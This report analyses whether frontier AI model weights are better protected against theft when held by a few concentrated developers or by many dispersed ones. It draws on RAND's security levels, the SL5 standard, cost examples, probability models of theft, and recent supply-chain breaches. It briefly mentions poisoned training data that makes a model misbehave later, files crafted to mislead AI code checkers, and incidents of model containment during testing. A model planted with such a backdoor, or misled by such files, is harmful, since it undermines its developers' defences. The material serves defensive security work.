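# Securing a Few Concentrated Frontier AI Models or Many Dispersed Ones Against Theft

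## Model weights, the people who might steal them, and three meanings of concentration

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers it learned during training. To produce a reply, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, and almost everything the model can do depends on the weights. Developers store them as ordinary files. Anyone who copies those files and has enough suitable chips can run the model, alter it and use it for any purpose, outside the developer's control.

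Model weights are a target for theft, especially those of frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models available at the time. A few companies train such models today, and AI policy researchers disagree about whether the weights would be safer in even fewer hands. A holder is an organisation with a full copy of a frontier model's weights. One rich holder can pay for defences that ten modest ones cannot afford, but a foreign intelligence service then has only one place to break into.

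### Weights as files

Someone who steals a frontier model avoids the high cost of training it and pays only the low cost of running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief also needs the architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together, but RAND considers this harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might work it out from the weight files.

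Model weight files are large, though not by the standards of modern storage. Developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, rarely publish file sizes, so the clearest evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has one trillion weights. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, gave its download size as 958.52 gigabytes, or about one byte per weight. It fits on a one-terabyte disk, and a connection of one gigabit per second would transfer it in a little over two hours.

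The size of model weights still helps the defender somewhat. An engineer can memorize an idea but not a terabyte of numbers, and a transfer that large is easier to spot or block. If a developer limited outbound traffic from its storage system to one megabyte per second, copying out a file the size of Kimi K2 would take eleven days. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal work.

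A thief also needs hardware to run a stolen model. For its later model Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on countries that depend on foreign AI. A hobbyist with such a model's files would have to find that equipment to use them, while an intelligence service or a large company would have far less trouble getting it.

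Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the model keeps answering customers as before, so the owner learns of the theft only if a log recorded the transfer, an informant talks, or the thief uses the model openly. RAND reports that most intrusions by persistent, well-resourced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew about never became public.

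The lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by an international panel of experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. However, RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, in which the developer permanently lost control of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

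The owner also cannot reverse a theft. A company that loses a password can change it, but it cannot change or delete a copy of its model's weights on someone else's computers, and the thief can duplicate that copy or pass it on. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes weights that reach the public as "irreversibly proliferated". The paper warns of theft by a rival superpower, but suggests that the public release of a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction could be far worse, because terrorists could then use it too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a thief also escapes the laws, contracts and concern for reputation that push a legitimate developer to deploy its model safely.

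Model weights are easier to secure than most of a developer's other secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the unpublished know-how of training a model, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Weights are a discrete digital object, so a developer can decide how many places will have them. Choosing between few holders and many only makes sense for an asset of this sort.

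### Attackers and defences

RAND's 2024 report supplies the vocabulary that most later work on the subject uses. Its team interviewed 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways in which somebody might get at the weights. A method went on the list if the team found evidence of its use in real attacks, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The 38 methods fall into nine categories:

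- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI systems
- unusual ways of reaching data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, meaning the recruitment, pressure or placement of people

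Attackers can use each of these categories independently to reach the same file. Better software does not protect against an engineer who takes a bribe, and RAND warns that extra spending against one category does not make up for a gap in another.

The experts then scored how feasible each method is for attackers of different strength, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim has the defences of an average technology company. They judged eight of the methods likely infeasible for attackers weaker than a capable state, but feasible for such a state. Each score describes a single operation, so the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is higher when many try.

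This work produced two matching scales. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) ranks attackers by their people, time, money and existing tools. Security level (SL1 to SL5) ranks defences by the strongest attacker they can probably stop. Security levels are cumulative, so a holder at SL3 also has every protection of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker (OC) | Example of an attacker | Defence (SL) | Example of a measure the level adds |
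|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who tries the same trick on thousands of addresses | Likely stops amateurs | Staff need more than a password to log in |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000, own tools | A freelance hacker looking for an easy victim | Likely stops most opportunistic professionals | Weights stay on servers and never on laptops |
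| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | A criminal gang, or a resentful researcher | Likely stops crime syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, the resources of a state | A routine operation by a leading intelligence agency | Likely stops most such routine operations | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave |
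| 5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few operations that a leading state ranks above all others | Could plausibly stop most such operations | Weights not in use for customers sit on a network with no link to the outside |

The budgets rise tenfold at OC2 and OC4 and a hundredfold at OC3 and OC5. A billion dollars for one operation is plausible. Miles Brundage recalls in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reportedly cost about that much. These figures can still understate a state's capability, because a state that already has tools and footholds can reuse them at little extra cost. For that reason, RAND cautions against judging a defence by how much it costs to break.

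RAND puts insiders and criminal gangs together in the third level because robust protection against either takes a similar investment. Insiders have less money and skill than the gangs, but they start with access. They may act for money or out of resentment, but *Superintelligence Strategy* also mentions staff who might release weights because they believe that everyone should have the technology.

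The interviewed experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but split on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against anybody, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, that some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and that developing it might take around five years. To allow for secret capabilities, RAND's benchmarks also require two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

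The security levels rate protection against copying a model. Someone who can copy a model may also be able to sabotage it, for instance by altering the weights, which RAND left out of scope. Defences against theft will often prevent sabotage too, because attackers can use many of the same routes for both, but a holder's security level does not measure its resistance to sabotage.

### Three meanings of concentration

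Writers who call AI development concentrated may mean any of three counts, and the difference matters a good deal for theft.

The most familiar meaning of concentration is the number of developers who train frontier models. Proposals for a single national project concern this number. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), for example, examines a scenario in which the United States government brings all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that equals people across most kinds of work) into one project under its direct control. When there are fewer developers, a thief who wants the best model has fewer candidates to choose from.

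The number of holders is a separate count, and it can exceed the number of developers because a developer may give full copies of the weights to others. RAND thinks weights need protection in five environments, including "on-premises deployment", where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. Each such organisation has its own staff and suppliers, and its own security team, which may be good or bad.

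Concentration can also mean having few copies and access paths. A copy is one stored or running instance of the weights at one site. An access path is any person, machine, supplier or interface through which somebody can reach a copy, and all the access paths together make up the attack surface. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes limiting copies to the data centre that trained the model and perhaps a few others, whoever owns them. RAND's most urgent recommendations likewise include gathering all of a developer's copies on a limited number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Its experts disagreed about how far to go, and some said that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens.

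Attackers can reach even a single copy of a model's weights in many ways. Engineers can run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a feature of some chips that shields data from the rest of the computer while processing it. But according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, the most advanced of these environments still depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights.

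The three counts often move together, but they need not. A country might have four frontier developers, each of which keeps its weights at two of its own sites and clears 30 employees to work with them. That makes four developers, four holders, eight copies and 120 cleared people. Suppose the government then merges the four companies into one project, which keeps the weights at two sites. The project also gives them to three cloud companies, which serve customers from ten sites each, and to the defence ministry, which runs the model at two. If each of these five organisations clears 30 people, the country now has one developer, five holders, 34 copies and 150 cleared people.

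Development has become as concentrated as it can be, while the weights have spread. Before the merger, a thief who broke into one site got one of four models, perhaps not the best of them. Now a thief who breaks into any of the 34 sites gets the best model the country has. The government could instead have kept the merged project's weights at its own two sites and served everyone from there. That would have meant one developer, one holder and two copies, and either arrangement could fairly be called centralised AI.

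Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging Western AGI efforts, makes this point more generally. Some parts of the attack surface, such as the number of separate security systems that might fail, grow with the number of projects. Other parts, such as the number of people and buildings, grow with total size. A merged project much bigger than the companies it replaced could therefore have more attack surface than all of them combined.

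### The two claims

One side of the debate holds that a small number of holders can be guarded well. Money and skilled defenders are scarce, and a country with only one holder can use all of them to protect it. Forethought expects that a single project would have more to spend on security than any one of several projects, fewer systems that could fail, and closer access to the government's own protection. That access could matter because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments have classified intelligence about attackers that private developers lack.

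Others argue that when only a few developers hold frontier models, a state can concentrate its resources on stealing from them. A foreign intelligence service that faces one clear leader does not have to guess which company will be ahead next year. Forethought adds that attacks on a centralised project might come earlier and be more intense, leaving it less time to build its defences. If those defences fail, the loss is greater. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cautions that a centralised project with poor security might damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

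Forethought thinks both claims are probably true of a single project: its weights would be harder to steal, but the motive to steal them would be stronger. It does not know how these effects balance. They are hard to compare partly because they depend on different counts. How hard the weights are to guard depends mainly on the number of holders, copies and access paths, while the motive to steal them depends mainly on how many developers have a model worth stealing. After the first merger in the invented country, a spy had only one model worth stealing but 34 places to look for it.

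## What high security costs and what a large developer can afford

The argument that a few holders can guard their weights better than many depends on how security costs change with a developer's size. Some costs are about the same for large and small developers, so a large developer can spread them over more revenue, and a merged developer pays them once where several companies used to pay separately. Other costs rise with every employee, site and customer, and a large developer saves little on those.

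### Fixed and growing costs

Design work is the clearest fixed cost. A chip that decrypts weights only inside itself takes years of development, which costs the same whether buyers order ten thousand chips or a million. A counterintelligence team, which looks for foreign spies and the employees they recruit, also needs a minimum number of people to do its job.

Background checks, guards, inspections of delivered equipment and code checks are growing costs. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal published by the American think tank IFP, Nevo notes that a leading AI company's software can run to billions of lines, which makes it hard to secure.

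The costs of vetted staff and isolated buildings are partly fixed and partly grow with the size of the operation. Even a tiny developer needs one shielded building and one group of cleared engineers, but a second building costs about as much as the first.

The amount a merger saves on security depends on how much of the cost is fixed and how much grows with AI spending. Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion a year on AI, plus $1 billion on a fixed security programme and 2% of their AI spending on guards, checks and monitoring. Together they pay $6 billion for security. After a merger they need only one fixed programme, so the same protection costs $2 billion. The merged developer could instead keep spending $6 billion and buy much better protection. Now suppose the fixed programme costs $100 million and the growing part is 10% of AI spending. The five pay $5.5 billion before the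 merger and $5.1 billion after it, so security gives them little reason to merge.

A developer's size probably matters least at the lowest security levels. For SL1, RAND advises organisations to use existing security products and cloud providers, because home-made defences are more likely to add flaws than to remove them. The suppliers spread the fixed costs over thousands of customers. From SL3 upwards, a developer has to pay for more of the work itself. RAND's list for SL3 includes a well-funded team of elite outside testers with access to the developer's code, and security staff with experience of state-backed attackers. A developer with 200 employees needs these about as much as one with 5,000. But other items on the list cost more as a developer grows, such as routine sweeps for hidden devices, manual monitoring of sensitive work, and security checks on every supplier, including the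 makers of the air conditioners.

### The SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what SL5, the top security level, would require of a developer. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators. The group wants frontier developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to.

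The draft of March 2026 adds to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which many high-security organisations already follow. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, leaving many other measures required for SL5 to later versions. The 43 controls fall into 10 families. The last column below is this report's judgement about costs, which the draft does not sort this way.

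| Family | Controls | Example | Likely behaviour of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | Hardware caps how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights | Grows with sites and traffic |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Engineers inspect and test components on delivery | Grows with purchases |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Chip contracts specify security features before the design is final | Mostly fixed |
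| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips refuse to run code without a valid signature | Mostly fixed |
| Access control | 4 | Two people must approve sensitive operations | Grows with staff and incoming data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Double doors stop one person from slipping in behind another | Grows with sites |
| Personnel security | 3 | Every job has one of five sensitivity levels | Grows with staff |
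| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software runs next to the weights | Grows with the amount of new code |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips prove their identity to each other | Mostly fixed |
| Program management | 1 | A dedicated team handles insider threats | Fixed at first, then grows with staff |

Only 11 of the 43 controls are classed as having mostly fixed costs, and most of those concern hardware. But the number of controls is a poor guide to spending, since one new chip feature may cost more than thousands of background checks.

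A developer has to plan the buildings for an SL5 network years ahead because it cannot quickly convert an ordinary data centre. Every machine on the network has to stand in rooms built to the rules American intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken barrier, and builders add shielding against stray radio signals, which can reveal what a computer is doing.

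Developers need to request chip security features early because chip makers must include them before the design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can lock the rest of the computer out of their memory even when an attacker controls that computer. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this protection still depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report, adds that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its electrical emissions. Outsiders can hardly check this because the designs are secret. A chip maker is more likely to redesign a product for its biggest customers than for a small laboratory, but it could then sell the improved chip to everyone.

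Workforce is third on the list, and the difficulty is partly legal. A company can ask its staff to fill in a long disclosure form and can interview their acquaintances, but it lacks the powers of a government investigator. The draft therefore leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that, under a 2026 US presidential memorandum, agencies may offer AI companies help with vetting. Under the draft's rules, only people with the highest clearance may enter the secure zones without an escort, at least two of them must be present at all times, and each must pass a new check every 13 months.

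Work inside such a site would be slower. Within the isolated SL5 network, the weights sit in separate weight enclaves, where engineers may not write and run code interactively. They must test their code elsewhere and get it signed first. Each enclave must fit in a single building, and transfers too big for its capped connection must travel on encrypted disks. The authors accept that this may rule out training one model across several distant sites, and they ask other researchers for ideas.

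A cap on outgoing data also works less well for a busy developer. If its legitimate output needs ten megabytes per second instead of one, a thief who controlled the whole connection could copy a model the size of Kimi K2 in little more than a day instead of eleven days. The developer can reduce the outflow, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. It can also build more enclaves, but then it has more copies to guard. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap only works while the weights are much larger than the output that must leave.

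### The price of the top level

The SL5 standard gives no estimate of cost, staff numbers or lost productivity. Nevo's proposal puts the price of building full-scale, government-owned SL5 data centres at "tens of billions" of dollars. It gives no breakdown, so readers cannot tell how much more a secure data centre costs than an ordinary one of the same size, which is the cost that matters here.

The largest developers could raise such a sum. In autumn 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reported that Anthropic had arranged $63 billion of debt to pay for TPUs, Google's AI chips. A small start-up could not borrow that much, especially for security. If SL5 costs anything like Nevo's figure, only a few developers or a government could afford it.

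Delay may cost as much as construction. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 study of where countries can build data centres, estimates that starting a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its value. The study considered delays from permits and power connections, not security. But if special construction delayed a site ten times as large by a year, and the loss grew in proportion, the developer would lose over $5 billion, not counting the cost of guards.

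Technology is less of an obstacle than it was when RAND set out the levels in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 site that developers could build with proven technology. The site would run finished models but not train new ones, and it would have limited connectivity, fixed software and strict limits on who may enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer whose revenue comes from millions of customers could not move its main business there.

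The SL5 standard has a similar limit. It covers training and internal use, and the public cannot reach anything on its network. In her 30 May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running models at SL5 at all. This may matter less in time, because the standard's main use case is a developer close to fully automating its AI research. According to the standard, such a developer will probably get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

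Developers cannot buy some kinds of protection, however much they spend. Thiergart argued in the talk that a company can reach SL4 without much outside help, but that SL5 requires the industry and the government to work together. The standard mentions encryption devices that only governments and their contractors may use, and a US programme for trusted chip suppliers that is closed to other companies. A large developer has an advantage in getting such protection only if its size makes the government more willing to help it.

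### Where developers stand

Thiergart said in May 2025 that developers did not state their security levels publicly. She estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few advanced ones might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She talks to these companies often as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, so she is better informed than most outsiders, but her estimate is informal and now well over a year old.

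It may also have been generous, because in the same talk Thiergart mentioned that some weights still sat on researchers' own machines and laptops. That breaks one of the SL2 rules, so a developer that allows it has not fully met SL2, whatever its other defences.

Other public ratings are of little help in checking Thiergart's. An undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most developers at SL2 or SL3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* finds that current best practice does not reach SL5. It expects that, without a special effort, developers will automate AI research before they reach that level. That page describes her own project, so it is not independent.

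Developers' published security plans do not show what they have achieved. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI named no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both plans may have changed since then. There are also signs of more serious work. The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed to the SL5 standard, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Thiergart's profile at MATS, a research training programme, reports that her team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, which it does not name.

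Actual break-ins are better evidence than plans. Mowshowitz reported in autumn 2026 that security testers had got into Anthropic's workspace on Slack, a commercial messaging service, through flaws in other companies' software. Staff discuss their work on Slack, so an intruder could learn who has access to what, even though a developer doesn't keep its weights there. He also mentioned that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and commented that there was "more work left to do".

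If Thiergart is roughly right, the leading developers have yet to use much of their size advantage. Most were still working on security measures that a much smaller company could afford.

### AI as a defender

The developer of the strongest model can use it before anyone else, perhaps months before the public, to search its own code for flaws, read access logs for signs of intrusion and rewrite old software. Checking billions of lines of code, one of the largest growing costs, could then depend mainly on computing power, which large developers have in abundance. If so, the gap in security between large and small holders would widen even if both spent the same share of their income.

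In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart pointed to a recent milestone, the use of OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the world's computing. By autumn 2026 such discoveries had become common enough for Mowshowitz to give them a regular heading, "The Hackening". He noted that testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important break-ins so far, so there had been little damage, but he did not expect this to last.

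The Chinese developer Moonshot's account of its own model supports the idea of a widening gap. Moonshot says it deliberately made its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro weaker at cyberattacks than it could have, and that the model remains behind the best closed models at them. If both claims are true, a small holder that relies on freely available models has a weaker tool for finding its own security flaws than the leading developers have, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill in attack and defence.

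However, according to the same announcement, Moonshot plans to raise the cyber ability of its open models step by step, citing the needs of defenders. Developers of closed models also sell access to them, so a smaller holder can often gain much of the leader's advantage after a delay by buying access. How much the head start is worth depends on how long that delay lasts and on whether the public version refuses security work that the internal version will do.

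The break-in at Anthropic shows another limit. Anthropic has some of the strongest models in the world, but the testers got in through somebody else's software. A developer cannot repair a supplier's product, even if the developer's own model has found the flaw, and a larger developer usually has more suppliers.

An AI defender can also be attacked. Thiergart and colleagues warn of files written to mislead a model that checks code, and of corrupted training data that makes a model misbehave later. They want developers to isolate and screen everything that comes in from outside, but admit that nobody can yet reliably detect files or data prepared by a skilled attacker. Defenders are also slower to adopt new tools. Nevo explains that they have to evaluate a tool, get approval and install it on critical systems, while an attacker can use it at once. A large developer with many critical systems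 might take longer than a small one. The strongest model probably helps its owner's defences, but the evidence from 2026 does not show that it has yet made any leading developer hard to break into.

### From "can afford" to "will buy"

A developer that can pay for SL5 may still decide not to. According to Nevo, the developer would suffer only part of the damage from a theft, and a company that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind rivals that do not. RAND found a similar problem in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, where government agencies and industry groups introduced security rules because they believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

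In a race, the main drawback of high security is probably the time it takes. Thiergart thinks that the strict separation of information common in secret government programmes would reduce an AI company's productivity too much, that US security clearances take too long, and that few top engineers would agree to move to a remote site in the desert. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI and Anthropic both still build mainly on Slack because nobody has had time to find something better. If he is right, two of the richest developers are putting off a fairly modest improvement, and lack of money can hardly be the reason.

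How much a race limits a developer's security depends on how close its rivals are. Suppose a security programme slows research by 20% for a year, so the developer loses 2.4 months of progress. If its closest rival is three months behind, the developer loses most of its lead. If the rival is a year behind, the developer still has a lead of more than nine months. A developer with a long lead can therefore adopt measures that would be ruinous in a close race, even with the same budget.

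Brundage argues that some AI systems are worth protecting from skilled state attackers, and that weights in particular are a good target for protection. He disagrees with people he half-jokingly calls "security doomers", who think such protection is impossible or would slow research too much to be worthwhile, though he finds their view reasonable. A company can guard its weights without putting its whole staff under the same restrictions. The SL5 standard also leaves most research outside the weight enclaves, under looser rules.

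The Task Force tries to get around the problem of time by separating preparation from use. A developer would order suitable chips, design its buildings and start vetting staff now, but adopt the slower working methods only after it decides to activate SL5. Nevo likewise argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress. This makes early spending easier to justify, but it only postpones the hard decision to activate SL5. A developer would need SL5 most when its models are about to automate AI research. In a close race, losing a month would also do the most harm then, so the developer would be most tempted to wait.

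A developer without rivals would not face this pressure, and it would lose more from a theft. A thief who ran the stolen model as a competing service would end the developer's monopoly, whereas a company that already had four competitors would only gain a fifth competitor. Both considerations suggest that a sole leader would spend more on security than the same company would in a race.

Other considerations could lead a sole developer to spend less on security. Customers who worry about security cannot switch if there is no other supplier. A regulator or board would have no similar firm to compare the company's defences with, so weak security may go unnoticed for longer. Nevo's point about damage still applies, because most of the harm from a stolen model may fall on people who have no stake in the company.

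Even a single American developer would be racing against Chinese ones, and might put off security for the same reasons that several American companies do now. A merger would give it a larger budget and perhaps a longer lead over domestic rivals. Whether it paid for SL5 security would depend on how far behind it believed its foreign competitors were, and on whether anyone had the authority to require it to.

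## How the risk of theft grows with the number of holders

Suppose each holder of a frontier model has bought all the protection it will buy and still has some chance of having its weights stolen within the next year. The chance that a thief steals a model from at least one holder then depends on each holder's risk and the number of holders.

### The chance of at least one theft

Call the first holder's risk p1, the second's p2, and so on up to pn for the last of n holders. The first holder keeps its weights with a probability of 1 − p1. If a theft from one holder makes a theft from another neither more nor less likely, the probability that all of them keep their weights is the product of the separate probabilities. In every other case at least one holder loses its weights, and the probability of that is

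1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)

Nobody knows the true risks, so the numbers here are only illustrations. If each holder has a 5% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 5% with one holder, 22.6% with five (1 − 0.95^5), and 40.1% with ten.

The risk of theft compounds over years as it does over holders. A single holder with a risk of 5% a year has a 22.6% chance of losing its weights within five years. Five such holders have a 72.3% chance of at least one theft over the same period.

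By the same formula, if five developers with a 5% risk each merge into one, a theft becomes less likely as long as the merged developer's risk is below 22.6%. The merger would therefore reduce the risk even if spies were four times as likely to succeed against the merged developer as against any one of the five.

Holders rarely have equally good security, and one weak holder can add more risk than several strong ones. If four holders each have a 5% chance of theft and a fifth has a 40% chance, the chance of at least one theft is 51%. Making the four strong holders perfectly secure would lower that only to 40%, while raising the weak holder to their standard would lower it to 22.6%. Taking the weights away from the weak holder would lower it only slightly further, to 18.5%.

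These examples assign a risk to each holder, but some of that risk comes from individual people and buildings. If every employee with access to the weights has a 0.1% chance each year of passing them to a spy, three developers with 100 such employees each have a combined 25.9% chance of at least one such theft in a year. A merged developer that keeps all 300 has the same risk, and one that expands to 1,000 has a risk of 63.2%. Forethought noted that part of the attack surface, such as badly designed login systems, grows with the number of projects. A merger reduces only that part unless it also cuts the number of people with access.

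### Shared suppliers

The formula assumes that the holders' risks are independent. In practice, AI developers use much of the same free software, rent computers from the same cloud companies and hire the same contractors, so a single break-in can expose several of them.

In May 2026, self-spreading malicious code got into TanStack, a free software library for building websites. OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the code had reached two employees' computers and that the attackers had taken a limited amount of login material. It found no evidence that they had reached its intellectual property. Mistral (2026) traced its infection to one developer's device and reported no impact on its infrastructure.

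According to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, the attackers claimed to have taken five gigabytes of Mistral's internal code, which they described as material for training and adapting models, and asked $25,000 for it. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had briefly got into its system for managing source code, but said that the stolen data did not come from its core repositories.

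A state has used the same kind of route. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026 a system OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications downloaded a malicious version of Axios, another free library. A North Korean hacking group had tampered with the library.

The shared product can even be a security tool. LiteLLM is a free program that connects applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP got into it through a flaw in Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran automatically (SC Media, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*, 2026). The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for only 40 minutes. The security company CloudSEK estimated that they affected 2,500 organisations, possibly including Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, but the estimate is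 a reconstruction of who was exposed, and CloudSEK says it needs independent verification.

Mercor, a company that supplies specialists to help train models, confirmed a break-in through LiteLLM. Its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta reportedly paused work with it, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. In October 2026 another attacker put malicious code into LiteLLM. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours. Soon afterwards, the attacker tried stolen logins for Amazon's cloud to see which AI models they gave access to.

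Contractors who test models are another shared route to theft. Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly involved the same testing company (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*). Those incidents concerned the containment of models during security tests, not theft.

No developer has reported losing its weights in any of these cases. An infected laptop doesn't contain the weights if the developer follows RAND's rule for SL2, though stolen logins might help an attacker get closer to them. The cases show that one operation can reach several developers, with almost no extra effort for each additional one. They also show that an attack through a shared supplier need not have the same result everywhere. After the Axios incident, OpenAI began installing settings that would have blocked the TanStack download, but the two infected computers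 did not have them yet.

Developers with different suppliers can also share a risk, because they face the same attackers. If an intelligence agency has a method that defeats the usual SL3 defences, it can probably use it against every holder at that level, but if it has no such method, all of them may be safe from it.

The size of this effect depends on how much of each holder's risk is common to all. Every row of the table has five holders, each with a 5% risk. In the "partly shared" row, 3 of the 5 percentage points come from a break-in at a common supplier, which exposes the weights of all five holders.

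| Five holders at 5% each | At least one loses its weights | All five lose their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 22.6% | About 3 in 10 million |
| Partly shared risks | 12.6% | 3% |
| Fully shared risks | 5% | 5% |

If each holder's own risk stays the same, correlation between holders lowers the chance that at least one loses its weights and raises the chance that all of them do. Every row averages a quarter of a theft per year, but when holders share risks, the thefts occur in fewer years and affect more holders in each.

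A merger therefore reduces the risk of theft by less than the simple formula suggests. If all the risk came from common suppliers and common attackers, merging five developers would not reduce it at all, because the merged developer would still use the same libraries and face the same attackers. If the risks are partly shared, a merger helps only if the merged developer's own risk stays below 12.6%, rather than the 22.6% that the simple formula gives.

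These results don't mean that developers should want to share suppliers, because the table keeps each holder's risk at 5%, and a new common supplier may add to it. If the supplier adds a 3% chance of exposing all five holders at once, the chance of at least one theft rises from 22.6% to 24.9%, and the holders also face a 3% chance of losing all five models.

### Copying and destroying

A thief who wants a frontier model needs to succeed only once, while a saboteur who wants to leave a country without any has to destroy every copy. If five holders each have an independent 5% chance of losing their model to a saboteur, the chance that all five lose theirs is about 3 in 10 million.

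Economists distinguish weakest-link problems from best-shot problems. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells the standard example of the first kind, which Jack Hirshleifer published in 1983. The inhabitants of a low island each build a stretch of sea wall. The sea floods the whole island once it rises above the lowest stretch, so everybody has only as much protection as the least careful neighbour provides. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link problem. In a best-shot problem the strongest contribution decides the outcome, as when a city has several walls and an enemy must get over the highest.

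*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) applies the terms "weakest-link" and "best-shot" to attack and defence. In the model, the defender of a weakest-link network must hold every target, while the defender of a best-shot network needs to hold only one. Keeping frontier weights secret is close to the weakest-link case, and keeping at least one model in existence is close to the best-shot case.

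The same set of holders can thus be likely to lose at least one model but unlikely to lose them all. With the four holders at 5% and the one at 40%, perfect security at one of the 5% holders would reduce the chance of losing every model to zero but barely change the chance of losing at least one.

Shared suppliers matter much more for whether at least one model survives than for whether all of them stay secret. In the partly shared case, the chance of losing all five models is 3%, roughly 100,000 times higher than with independent risks. A government worried about sabotage would therefore want its developers to use different software and cloud companies. Based on the table's figures, however, that variety would make at least one theft more likely, unless it also lowered each developer's own risk.

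Besides destroying a model, a saboteur can secretly alter its weights. Altering one model is enough to harm its users, so a saboteur, like a thief, needs to succeed only once. But the harm is limited to that holder's users, whereas a stolen frontier model can be used against anyone.

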